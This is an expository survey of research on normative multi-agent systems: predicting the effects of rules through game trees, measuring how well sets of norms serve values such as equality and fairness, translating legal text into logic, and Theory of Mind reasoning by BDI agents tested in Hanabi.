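Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, so it works even if no one is willing to punish. Montes and colleagues show its effect in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. Without regulation, both always defect and end with 9 each. With a rule that makes a third defection in a row impossible, each must cooperate at least once, and both end with 12 in every outcome the software predicts.

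### The fishers game

The fullest example in the paper comes from a 1994 book by Ostrom and two co-authors. Alice and Bob start on the shore, and each sails to one of two fishing spots. Spot 1 is worth 10 and spot 2 is worth 5. If they choose different spots, each keeps the one they chose and the game ends. If they choose the same spot, each then decides whether to stay or leave for the other one. Leaving reduces a fisher's payoff by 2. If only one leaves, they end up at different spots. If both stay or both leave, they fight. The winner gets the value of the spot and the loser gets -6. The stronger fisher is more likely to win, and the published results imply that Alice wins about 63% of fights.

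Montes and colleagues compare three rule sets:

- **Default.** There are no regulations, and the game runs as above.
- **First-in-time, first-in-right.** Fishers who head for the same spot race there. The winner keeps it and the loser has to leave. Speed determines the odds, and Bob wins 62% of races.
- **First-to-announce, first-in-right.** This builds on the race rule. One fisher, chosen at random, announces a spot before anyone leaves the shore. An announcer who goes there is guaranteed the spot. If the announcer goes elsewhere and meets the other fisher, they race for it.

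The table gives the published predictions, with Bob as the announcer. The average earnings follow from the published probabilities and payoffs.

| Rule set | Predicted behaviour | Chance of a fight | Alice's average earnings | Bob's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Both choose at random, favouring spot 1 | 51% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| First-in-time | Both race to spot 1, and the loser moves to spot 2 | 0% | 5.7 | 7.3 |
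| First-to-announce | Bob announces spot 1 and goes there, and Alice goes to spot 2 | 0% | 5 | 10 |

The race prediction is easy to confirm. Alice is slower, but racing gives her 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 3 = 5.66 on average, more than the 5 she would get by sailing straight to spot 2. The loser's journey wastes 2, so the two agents earn 13 in total. An announcement avoids the wasted journey and raises the total to 15, but it also decides who gets the better spot. In her thesis, Montes always gives the role of announcer to Alice.

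However, the default prediction is not an equilibrium under the stated payoffs. Suppose both have sailed to spot 1. In the published strategies, Bob always stays and Alice leaves 18% of the time. But if Bob always stays, Alice gets 0.63 × 10 - 0.37 × 6, or about 4.1, from staying and only 3 from leaving, so she should never leave. If she never leaves, Bob should leave, because leaving gives him 3 while fighting gives him about -0.1.

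Correcting this changes the prediction. Alice can now count on 10 from spot 1 whatever Bob does, so she sails there. Bob sails straight to spot 2 and earns 5, which is better than he would do by following her and then leaving. The default rules now lead to no fights, and the fishers earn 15 between them. The race rule then makes things worse overall, because it adds a wasted journey without preventing any violence.

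The fault seems to be in the solver, not the game tree. The software searches for strategies that minimise the players' incentive to deviate, and this search can get stuck where some incentive remains. A user could catch the problem by checking at every decision whether either player would gain by switching.

### What the predictions depend on

A game can also have several equilibria. Suppose both fishers have sailed to spot 2. In the published strategies, Alice stays with probability 0.41 and Bob with probability 0.30, which is an equilibrium and leads to a fight 54% of the time. It is also an equilibrium for one fisher always to stay and the other always to leave, in which case they never fight. The software returns only one equilibrium, so Alice could judge a rule by violence that would not occur in another, equally valid one. She could guard against this by computing all the equilibria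 and checking whether her judgement of the rule depends on which one she uses.

The predictions also assume that players pursue their own payoffs without error, so whether a norm looks effective can depend on the motives assumed. Montes and colleagues test a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which one agent can gain 3 by an act that makes each of the others lose 1. A monitor notices the act with probability 0.6 and can then make the first agent lose 9, but loses 2 itself by doing so. Since punishing brings the monitor no benefit, the predicted monitor never punishes, and the first agent always commits the act. Adding another agent to punish monitors that don't punish changes nothing, because that agent would also lose by punishing. But if the monitor were indignant enough to punish every act it noticed, the first agent could expect 0.4 × 3 - 0.6 × 6 = -2.4 from the act and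 would not commit it.

The engine does not fix those motives. Users can derive utilities from any facts about an outcome, and can replace the equilibrium with another model of choice. Montes uses financial payoffs in the thesis. The result is odd because Alice's owner has told her to look after equality, yet she predicts that she will race Bob for the better spot. If she would in fact give way to him, her forecast is wrong whatever Bob's motives are.

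ASL imposes other restrictions. Players know everything about the current state except the moves others are making at that moment, so ASL cannot describe a fishery where only Bob knows which spot is richer. Nobody can join, leave or change roles once the game has begun.

The size of the tree also limits the method. Two players with two actions each have four joint actions per round, so the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma has 4³ = 64 end points. Ten rounds would give more than a million, and ten players over three rounds more than a billion. Montes and colleagues point out that several processors can build different parts of the tree at once. This saves time but doesn't make the tree smaller, and Alice needs a new tree for every rule set she considers.

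### When one thing counts as another

Before Alice can predict the effect of the first-come rule, she has to know what the rule refers to, such as whether a net in the water holds a spot after the boat has gone back to harbour. This depends on constitutive norms, under which a physical fact counts as an institutional fact in a certain context. At an auction, for instance, raising a hand counts as bidding. Constitutive norms define what prescriptions refer to, but do not oblige or forbid anything themselves. A single ban on cheating can cover both reading a book in an exam and looking at an opponent's cards, because each counts as cheating in its own context.

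*Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) shows how a BDI agent can use such norms. Each norm is a triple ⟨BF, IF, C⟩ of a brute fact (a fact about the physical world), an institutional fact and a context. In the paper's example, a vehicle's speed counts as a driving offence when the vehicle is in a town and exceeds 50 km/h. The agent's beliefs have degrees of certainty and its desires have degrees of strength, both between 0 and 1.

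The agent uses these norms to extend its beliefs. If it believes the brute fact and the context, it infers the institutional fact and multiplies their certainties to get the certainty of the new belief. Suppose a net in the water holds a spot when the season is open. If Alice is 0.9 certain that Bob's net is in the water and 0.8 certain that the season is open, she believes with certainty 0.72 that Bob holds the spot. Multiplying is correct only if the two facts are independent. If Bob casts his net only in open season, seeing the net should also make Alice more certain that the season is open, so 0.72 is too low.

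The agent also uses the norms to turn desires about institutions into desires it can act on. In another example, agent *a* wants to be married to agent *b*, but no physical action is in itself "becoming married". Under a constitutive norm, a couple who formalise a marriage contract count as married, so *a* derives a desire to formalise the contract and plans to sign and register it. Agent *a* also wants a mortgage. Once it believes that the two are married, another norm becomes relevant, under which a married couple who formalise a deed get a mortgage.

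One of the inference rules is unsafe. When the context holds and the brute fact is false, the agent concludes that the institutional fact is false too. If bidders can raise a hand or call out, an agent that sees no raised hand will conclude that there has been no bid, even when someone has called out.

Criado and colleagues tested how well agents keep track of institutional facts in a simulation with ten constitutive norms and 20 physical facts. Agents could observe each institutional fact only a quarter of the time, and their observations contained errors. The researchers scored the agents with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing, and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs of 400 steps each.

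| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignores constitutive norms | 0.23 |
| Uses them, and trusts its inferences over its observations | 0.49 |
| Uses them, and trusts its observations over its inferences | 0.59 |

The advantage of using norms was greatest when agents could observe few institutional facts, and the best agent had no advantage when agents could observe all of them. The set-up favours the norm-using agents because they knew the exact norms that generated the institutional facts. Each institutional fact also had only one norm, so the simulation could not reveal the problem with the unsafe inference.

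A designer could include a constitutive norm in an ASL description by defining the institutional fact with an ordinary logical clause:

```
occupied(S) :- net_at(Boat, S), season(open).
```

A regulation could then forbid a fisher from going to a spot that is `occupied`. This would lose the degrees of certainty, because the engine treats each fact in a state as true or false and attaches probabilities only to the effects of actions. Criado and colleagues also assume that all agents interpret a norm in the same way. But if Bob thinks that a net holds a spot only while its boat is there, he and Alice will build different game trees from the same written rule.

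### Translating norms from natural language

So far, a person has written every rule by hand. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on learning agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) notes that users often have to write explicit norms by hand, which limits how far such systems can scale. Language models can now do part of this writing.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, the logic-programming language in which ASL is also implemented. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines. Such rules omit much of the background, for example that a road with a solid white line has at least two lanes. The researchers therefore prompted the model to identify who may or may not do what and under which conditions, then describe the scene in plain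 words with the missing background filled in, and only then write the Prolog rule and a short explanation.

This method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. Direct translation, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, got 12 right. Translation from a more regular, semi-controlled form of English, also with 19 examples, got 11 right. The differences are only a few rules, so they are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may make fewer mistakes.

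*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a larger set of 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology. Its system classifies each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, expresses it as a logical formula and converts the formula into a constraint that software can check against data. The system classified 86.9% of the rules correctly. For 79.2%, it produced a formula that it could process, whether or not the formula captured the rule's meaning. An accuracy test comparing 69 of the final constraints with a reference set gave an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect.

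The system was much worse at classifying norms in unfamiliar documents. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its average F1 score across norm types was 0.370, down from 0.810, and its score for permissions was 0.038. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because leases grant permissions with the phrase "shall be entitled", while the system associates "shall" with obligation.

Such a mistake would distort Alice's predictions. Suppose the first-come rule reads, "The first boat shall be entitled to keep the spot." This permission lets the winner of the race stay or leave. Translating it into ASL as a regimented obligation would remove every option except staying, so the tree would lose all the branches where the winner leaves. The mistranslated rule would still run without an error message, so somebody has to compare it with the original wording.

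Besides the translated norm, the game engine needs a description of what the players can do without the norm, what their actions lead to and what each outcome is worth to them. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) presents GameInterpreter, which uses a language model to turn a description of a whole game into a game tree, including the actions and payoffs that a translated norm leaves out. The tree is in the format of Gambit, an established game theory program that can then compute the equilibria. But GameInterpreter produces a finished tree rather than a list of rules with priorities, so Alice could not add a proposed norm to the existing rules and rebuild the game. She would have to describe the game again with the norm in force, then check that nothing else had changed between the two versions.

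## Measuring how well a set of norms serves a value

From the game tree, Alice knows which outcomes a rule can lead to and how likely each one is. Her semantics function scores each outcome by a value. Montes and Sierra combine the two into a single number, the alignment of a normative system $N$ with a value $v$. It is the average score of the final state:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \sum_{z} P_N(z)\, f_v(z)$$

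Here $z$ runs over the possible final states, and $P_N(z)$ is the probability of ending in $z$ when the norms $N$ are in force. If a system is too large to represent as a tree, a program can simulate many runs and average their final scores.

In the warden example, the warden acts with probability 0.25, in which case Alice ends with 2 and Bob with 9. Otherwise, Alice ends with 8 and Bob with 3. If Alice measures equality as $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index, the scores for these outcomes are 0.36 and 0.55, and the alignment is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.50. If the warden acted on three quarters of reports, Alice would leave, the two would end with 5 and 10 for certain, and the alignment would be 0.67. The first-come rule is worded the same in both cases, so Alice has to judge a rule together with its enforcement.

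### Scoring the path instead of the outcome

Sierra and colleagues had earlier defined alignment by the changes along the way. They add up how much an agent prefers each new state to the one before it, over all the paths that the system can take under a norm, and divide by the total number of steps:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{t} \mathrm{Prf}_v(s_{t-1}, s_t)}{\sum_p \text{length}(p)}$$

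The two definitions often agree. Suppose Alice derives her preferences from her semantics function by halving each change in score. Along a path of $l$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} \frac{f(s_t)-f(s_{t-1})}{2} = \frac{f(s_l)-f(s_0)}{2l}$$

If every path has the same length and starting point, and Alice uses the same probabilities for both calculations, the two definitions rank norms identically.

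Path-based and outcome-based scores mean different things, though. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the path-based approach to a self-driving car. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car in a safe state, so safety doesn't change and the norm's alignment with it is 0. A norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about -0.22. It is sensible that the slow-driving norm ranks higher, but it preserves perfect safety and still gets the same score as a norm that has nothing to do with safety. The outcome-based definition would give the slow-driving norm a score near +1.

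The rankings can also differ when the preferences do not come from scores for single states. One formula from Sierra and colleagues measures an agent's gain as a share of its new total. An agent that starts with nothing and gains 9 and then 3 averages 0.63 per step, while one that gains 3 and then 9 averages 0.88, although both end with 12. This formula can capture a preference for steady improvement. The order of gains does not affect the result under the outcome-based definition, nor would a season of fights between Alice and Bob unless the final state recorded them. Montes and Sierra mention the option of scoring every state on the path and taking the average or the minimum.

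A more serious difference is that Sierra and colleagues treat all transitions as equally probable, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If Alice weighted all four end points of the warden example equally, their average score would be 0.56 no matter how often the warden acted.

Their test case has the same limitation. Two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the three-round version above, and choose at random from their available actions. A fixed tax takes a third of every gain. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. Across 20,000 sampled games for each setting, an agent that simply preferred more equal gains found the incremental tax best whenever one player had only one action available, while the fixed tax did no better than no tax.

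If one player always cooperates and the other defects in five rounds, they earn 30 and 75 without a tax, 20 and 50 with the fixed tax, and 15 and 35 with the incremental one. The gap is 60% of the larger total in the first two cases and 57% in the third. But random players do not respond to a tax, so the test leaves out the main way norms work, which is changing what agents choose to do.

The definitions also differ in whose judgement they represent. Sierra and colleagues compute alignment from a particular agent's preferences. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, take the position of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority that can see everyone's wealth. They say this choice is specific to their example and that the method also works with individual preferences. Alice needs to use her own semantics function in the outcome formula.

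### Searching for the best norms

A program that can compute alignment can also search for the norms that maximise it. Earlier programs for generating norms mostly aimed at coordination. Alcaraz describes one called IRON, which produces norms that prevent conflicts between agents without over-regulating them. Montes and Sierra instead search for norms that promote a value. The designer writes each norm but leaves its numbers blank, and the search fills them in.

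Their tax simulation has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who try to avoid every payment, and the rest always pay. In each round, the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms then apply:

- **Collection** sets a tax rate on wealth for each group.
- **Redistribution** sets each group's share of the common fund, which grows by 5% before the agents get it back. Members of a group share equally.
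- **Detection** sets the chance of catching an evader in each round, up to 50%.
- **Fines** set the percentage that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax. Nobody pays more than they own.

This makes 12 numbers, which Montes and Sierra choose with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of 100 candidate norm sets. It repeatedly draws two at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then blends the numbers of two parents to make a new candidate. The five best candidates survive unchanged into the next generation. To measure a candidate's alignment, the program simulates the society 500 times for ten rounds each and averages the final scores. The search ends when a candidate's alignment passes 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

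They ran the search for equality, for fairness (again measured by the share of evaders in the poorest group) and for the product of the two alignment scores. They ran a fourth search to find the best compromise, maximising the lower of the two scores. The lists in the table run from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
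| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Detection (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Result on its own target | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The equality norms tax everyone at similar rates, so richer agents pay more in absolute terms, and then return the money roughly evenly. Under the fairness norms, evaders face a 45% chance of detection in each of ten rounds, so more than 99% of them get caught at least once. The poorest group receives only 2% of the fund, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of leaving it.

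Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the first two searches could stop at any candidate that scored above 0.9. There may be better norms, and very different norms that do equally well.

### Dividing the credit among norms

To find out which norms matter, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the norms are introduced one at a time, each improves the alignment by some amount when it is added. A norm's Shapley value is the average of that improvement over all possible orders.

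Suppose that detection achieves nothing without a fine, a fine achieves nothing without detection, and the two together raise the score by 0.8. Whichever comes second gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. For a set of norms $N$, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{N' \subseteq N \setminus \{n_i\}} \frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{N' \cup \{n_i\}} - \mathrm{Algn}_{N'}\right)$$

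The program removes a norm by resetting its numbers to a baseline of no taxes, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fines. The Shapley values should add up to the improvement over this baseline.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
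| Improvement over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Tax collection accounts for most of the equality. The fine in the equality norms contributes almost nothing, so a policymaker can learn very little from its level of 61%. For fairness, redistribution matters as much as the two norms aimed at evaders.

The zero for collection in the last column is harder to interpret, because a norm that helps in some combinations and does harm in others can also average zero. This cannot happen if adding a norm never lowers the alignment, but Montes and Sierra checked every combination and found that this was true only of the equality norms. The published figures in that column also add up to 0.83 instead of 0.88. The gap is too large to come from rounding, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

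The calculation needs the alignment of every combination of norms. Four norms have 16 combinations, but 20 norms would have more than a million.

### Compatibility between values

Norms chosen for one value may be bad for another. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree $d$ under some norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least $d$. The highest such $d$ is therefore the lowest of these alignments.

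| Norms | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.59 |
| Chosen for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.28 |
| Chosen for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Chosen for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Chosen as a compromise | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, but the baseline they published later does not support this. Fairness is -0.59 without any norms, so the equality norms improve it by 0.31. Fairness is still poor under these norms, and some evaders finish among the richest agents.

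The compromise norms score 0.03 higher than the product norms on equality but 0.14 lower on fairness, so a designer might well prefer the product norms. Compatibility also compares averages, which can differ from what happens in a single run. Suppose a set of norms is equally likely to produce an outcome that scores +1 on equality and -1 on fairness or one that scores the reverse. The norms' alignment with each value is 0, so the values count as compatible to degree 0, even though every outcome is as bad as possible for one of them.

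### Stating directly which values a norm supports

All of these numbers depend on a simulation, but the method in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) does not. A designer lists candidate norms and rates how far each one promotes or demotes each value, from -1 (totally demotes) to +1 (totally promotes). The designer also ranks the values and records which norms are incompatible, which are interchangeable, and which are more general versions of others.

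A program turns the ranking into numbers by giving each value the combined weight of the values immediately below it, plus a little more. A norm's utility is its support for each value times that value's weight, added up across all the values, and a set's utility is the sum of its norms' utilities. A standard solver then looks for the best set that contains no conflicts or redundant norms. It can also account for a budget and how many of the proposed norms the set represents.

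The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but the solver performed well in tests. On a desktop computer, the hardest problems took an average of 7 seconds with 1,000 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding values made little difference to these times.

Simple addition can favour several norms that serve a less preferred value over one that serves a more preferred value. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) illustrates this with an airport border. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely, and six others impose checks. The society prefers free movement, with a weight of 2, to safety, with a weight of 1. But three compatible safety norms add up to 3, so the solver chooses the checks. *Value-aligned AI*, a later overview by the same three researchers, calls this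 the problem of mediocre norms.

Their solution drops the degrees of support. The designer states only whether a norm promotes a value, and the program compares sets by their most preferred norms first, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters. At the airport, the program then chooses free movement. But no amount of safety can outweigh free movement, even if the free-movement norm helps only slightly and the checks would prevent a disaster. If the society ranks the two values equally, the program chooses the larger set, which is the three checks. A designer could influence that result by splitting one norm into several.

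### Information, cost and mistakes

Montes and Sierra's method requires a designer to supply a formula for each value and a working model of the society, including how its members behave. For many real decisions, nobody has such a model. Serramia and colleagues suggest using their own method, which needs no simulation, for a French website where citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law. With ten values, somebody would have to make 14,110 judgements about an article's support for a value, and also look for conflicts among nearly a million pairs of articles.

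Direct support requires much less computation. A full search of the tax system could require 25 million simulated runs to set 12 numbers (100 candidates in each of 500 generations, with 500 runs per candidate). Montes and Sierra concede that searches for very complex models may require too much computation to be practical. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) also uses evolutionary optimisation, but for several values at once. Alice has less to compute if she only wants to compare a few proposed rules, because she needs one game tree for each.

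The simulation can reveal interactions between norms that a sum of separate support scores misses. For example, a fine is useless if nobody detects evasion, but a designer who scores how well the fine supports fairness has to choose one number, whatever the other norms are. Simulation results can also contradict what a designer would probably expect from reading the norms. The compromise norms have the highest fine and a higher detection rate than the product norms, yet they do worse on fairness.

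Both methods can give badly wrong results if their input is mistaken. The simulated evaders try to evade in every round, whatever the fine. If real evaders responded to fines, the search would have optimised the norms for the wrong behaviour. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society. Someone could at least discover this mistake by comparing the predicted behaviour with what people do.

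An incorrect statement of support is harder to discover, because the method makes no prediction that could turn out false. *Value-aligned AI*, for example, lists a duty to show passports as supporting free movement and permission to cross the border as supporting safety, which is evidently the wrong way round. Given these links, a solver would select passport checks for a society that prefers free movement.

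The 2018 paper has a related problem. In its version of the airport example, the solver selects a norm that lets everyone cross without doing anything further, together with a duty for either locals or visitors to fill in a form. Nobody had marked these norms as incompatible. By the paper's formula, the duty also has negative utility because it fully demotes the preferred value, so free crossing alone would have been the best choice.

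### Can a norm be good in itself?

The two methods differ in how they connect norms to values. Montes and Sierra judge a norm only by its outcomes. They describe the other approach as implicitly deontological because its designer can declare that a norm supports a value without pointing to any outcome. Serramia and colleagues say only that their numerical method is not a strict implementation of consequentialism. A designer could still base the support scores on expected consequences or on a simulation.

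Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, point out that norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to promote, which is an argument for judging norms by their outcomes. The race rule at the fishery is an example if it was meant to prevent fights, because the corrected prediction had no fights to prevent.

But some norms seem to matter for what they express. Serramia and colleagues give the example of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, which promotes respect. Or suppose the harbour banned women from fishing at a time when no woman wanted to fish. The ban would not change anyone's catch or income, so it would not affect an equality score based on income, but many people would still say it violates equality.

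The designer could record the ban in the description of each outcome, as with the custom of taking turns, and give it a low score. But that score would come from the designer's opinion of the ban, as it does in the rival method, so simulation would add nothing to that part of the judgement.

The tax system has a similar problem. The fairness norms score 0.93 because nearly all the evaders end up in the poorest group. That group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are in it too, sharing the same 2% of the fund. Someone who thinks it unfair to keep honest people poor to punish evaders would reject these norms despite their score.

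Sileno and Zurek propose combining the two views by treating norms as constraints that define what is acceptable, and values as objectives to pursue within those limits. A designer choosing tax rules could, for example, require that the poorest group receive at least a fifth of the fund, then search for the fairest rules that comply. Protecting honest agents this way would probably lower the fairness score, and the designer could see by how much.

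## How a BDI agent takes another agent's viewpoint

Alice can now judge a rule by her own semantics function, but to estimate Bob's judgement, she has to reason from his beliefs instead of hers. Montes's thesis addresses this with TomAbd, an extension of the BDI agent written in Jason. The name combines Theory of Mind and abduction, which is reasoning backwards from an observation to something that would explain it.

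### Swapping one belief base for another

A TomAbd agent has clauses of the form `believes(agent, fact)`, which state what it thinks others believe. Suppose Bob has heard an old report that the fish stock on the north bank is high, and has passed it on to Alice. She knows that the stock is now low. Her belief base might contain these lines:

```
stock(north, low).
heard(bob, stock(north, high)).

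believes(bob, F) :- heard(bob, F).
believes(bob, told(alice, stock(north, high))).
believes(bob, { believes(alice, F) :- told(alice, F) }).
```

The first `believes` clause means that Bob believes whatever he has heard. In the other two, Bob believes that he told Alice the report and that she believes what people tell her. The braces allow a whole rule to be one of Bob's beliefs.

To take Bob's viewpoint, Alice collects every `F` for which `believes(bob, F)` follows from her belief base. If $T_A$ is the content of her belief base, her estimate of Bob's is

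$$T_{A,B} = \{\varphi \mid T_A \models \texttt{believes}(\text{bob}, \varphi)\}$$

where $\models$ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. The estimate contains `stock(north, high)`, the fact that Bob told Alice, and the rule in braces. It leaves out `stock(north, low)`, because no clause leads from Alice's knowledge of the stock to Bob's. Alice has therefore attributed to Bob a belief that she knows to be false, as children do when they pass the test with Sally and Anne.

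For second-order reasoning, she applies the same formula to the estimate:

$$T_{A,B,A} = \{\varphi \mid T_{A,B} \models \texttt{believes}(\text{alice}, \varphi)\}$$

This returns a single fact, `stock(north, high)`. Alice believes that the stock is low, but she thinks Bob believes both that it is high and that she agrees with him. She can expect him to look for her on the north bank. Without the rule in braces, the second query would return nothing, so a programmer who wants deeper reasoning has to supply rules for each level.

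The list of names, here [Bob, Alice], is the viewpoint. It can be any length, but it cannot start with the agent doing the reasoning or have the same name twice in a row.

Alice literally swaps her belief base for her estimate of Bob's. The software's documentation, *Theory of Mind + Abduction*, lists three methods for this: `backUpBeliefs` copies Alice's belief base, `adoptViewpoint` replaces it with the estimate, and `recoverBeliefs` restores the original. While the estimate is loaded, Alice reasons with her ordinary machinery. One backup is enough at any depth, because she always returns to her own beliefs. The whole task runs within one step of the reasoning cycle, because otherwise a new percept could arrive while Bob's beliefs were loaded, contaminate the estimate, and disappear when Alice restored the backup.

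### Working back from an action to a belief

Deduction infers $q$ from $p$ and the rule "if $p$ then $q$", while abduction uses the same rule to infer $p$ as a possible explanation of $q$. For example, if Bob sails north whenever he believes the stock there is high, and Alice sees him sail north, she can infer that he may believe the stock is high. This is only a hypothesis, because he may have had another reason.

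A program that does this needs a set $A$ of abducibles, which are the facts it may assume when they are missing. An explanation of an observation $Q$ is a subset $\Delta$ of $A$ such that

$$T \cup \Delta \models Q \quad\text{and}\quad T \cup \Delta \text{ violates no constraint.}$$

In TomAbd, the observation is another agent's action and $T$ is the estimate of that agent's belief base. The agent therefore needs rules for what it thinks others do in which circumstances, rules for which facts can be missing, and constraints that state what cannot be true together. Montes, in *Theory of Mind + Abduction*, divides the task into five steps. With Alice watching Bob, they are:

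1. Alice adopts Bob's viewpoint.
2. She tries to prove that he would take the action she observed. When she cannot prove a condition, she checks whether it is abducible. If it is, she assumes it and carries on. She searches for every such proof, so she may end up with several explanations.
3. She removes explanations that break a constraint from Bob's viewpoint.
4. She restores her own beliefs.
5. She checks the explanations again from her own viewpoint, and also drops any facts she already knew.

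The two checks can give different results. Suppose Alice had never heard of the old report. If she saw Bob sail north, she would infer that he believes the stock is high. That belief is consistent with everything else she thinks he believes, so she can add it to her model of him. But it contradicts what she knows about the stock, so she would reject it as a belief of her own. By default, the software only returns the explanations. The developer decides whether the agent stores them, and could make that depend on how much the agent trusts the other agent.

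### One hint in Hanabi

Montes tested TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's shared tokens to give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and identifies all the matching cards in one player's hand. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play and scores 0 if it loses all three. A perfect game scores 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test of Theory of Mind because there are too few tokens to tell everyone everything, so players have to convey more through their choice of action than the hint's literal content.

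Suppose Alice and Bob play with a third agent, Cathy. The red stack has reached 3. Alice announces that she will point to Cathy's fifth card as her only red one. Taken literally, this tells Cathy the colour and leaves five possible ranks. In a simplified form, the team's rule for giving such a hint might be:

```
action(Ag, hint(P, S, C)) :-
    has_card_colour(P, S, C) & has_card_rank(P, S, R) &
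    playable(C, R).
```

That is, an agent hints at the card in slot `S` if the team can play it now. Cathy uses the rule backwards.

Cathy first backs up her own beliefs and loads her estimate of Alice's. This estimate includes the heights of the stacks and Bob's cards, which both Cathy and Alice can see. It is incomplete for Cathy's hand, which Alice can see but Cathy cannot.

She then tries to prove `action(alice, hint(cathy, 5, red))`. The estimate doesn't include the colour of her fifth card, but colours of unseen cards are abducible, so she assumes that it is red. The rank is abducible too, and she tries all five. The last condition holds only for a rank one above the height of the stack, so only 4 completes the proof. The explanation is that the card is a red 4.

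Both facts pass the checks from Alice's viewpoint and from Cathy's own. Jason cannot store "one of these explanations is true" as a belief, so TomAbd stores the reverse, a rule that marks every other case as impossible:

```
imp[source(abduction)] :-
    ~has_card_colour(cathy, 5, red) |
    ~has_card_rank(cathy, 5, 4).
```

Cathy adds a second copy inside a `believes(alice, ...)` clause, so that the rule is there the next time she takes Alice's viewpoint.

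When her turn comes, Cathy goes through her action rules in order of priority, starting with the highest. For each rule, she lists the ways to fill the gaps in her knowledge, removes the impossible ones, and acts only if all the others lead to the same action. A red 4 is the only possibility left for the fifth card, so she plays it. She does not always need to identify a card to play it. In an example from Montes, a player knows from a hint that a card is a 3 and infers from somebody's move that it is blue or white. Either card would be playable, so the player plays it. If no rule gives a unique action, the function returns nothing, and the programmer has to provide a default.

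After each new set of percepts, the agent checks its stored explanations and deletes any that it can now derive without them.

### The Hanabi experiments

For each team size from two to five, Montes ran 500 games twice with the same card orders, once with the abduction task on and once with it off. All the players were TomAbd agents that used only first-order reasoning. Teammates followed the same simple conventions, which Montes based on the introductory level of a set compiled by online players.

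| Players | Score without / with | Points per hint without / with | Uncertainty removed by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 / 18.6 | 0.46 / 0.71 | 85% |
| 3 | 12.5 / 18.0 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 88% |
| 4 | 11.2 / 16.5 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 89% |
| 5 | 9.2 / 14.4 | 0.33 / 0.62 | 91% |

The gains in score and efficiency are statistically significant for every team size, and the average improvement in score rises from 27% with two players to 59% with five. Two hints, one for colour and one for rank, fully identify a card, so 0.5 points per hint is a natural benchmark for a team that uses only the literal content of its hints. Most games fell below this benchmark without Theory of Mind and above it with Theory of Mind.

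The last column needs some explanation. Each player has a probability for every possible identity of each of its cards. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the true identity, Montes measures its distance from the truth as

$$d = -\log_{25} p$$

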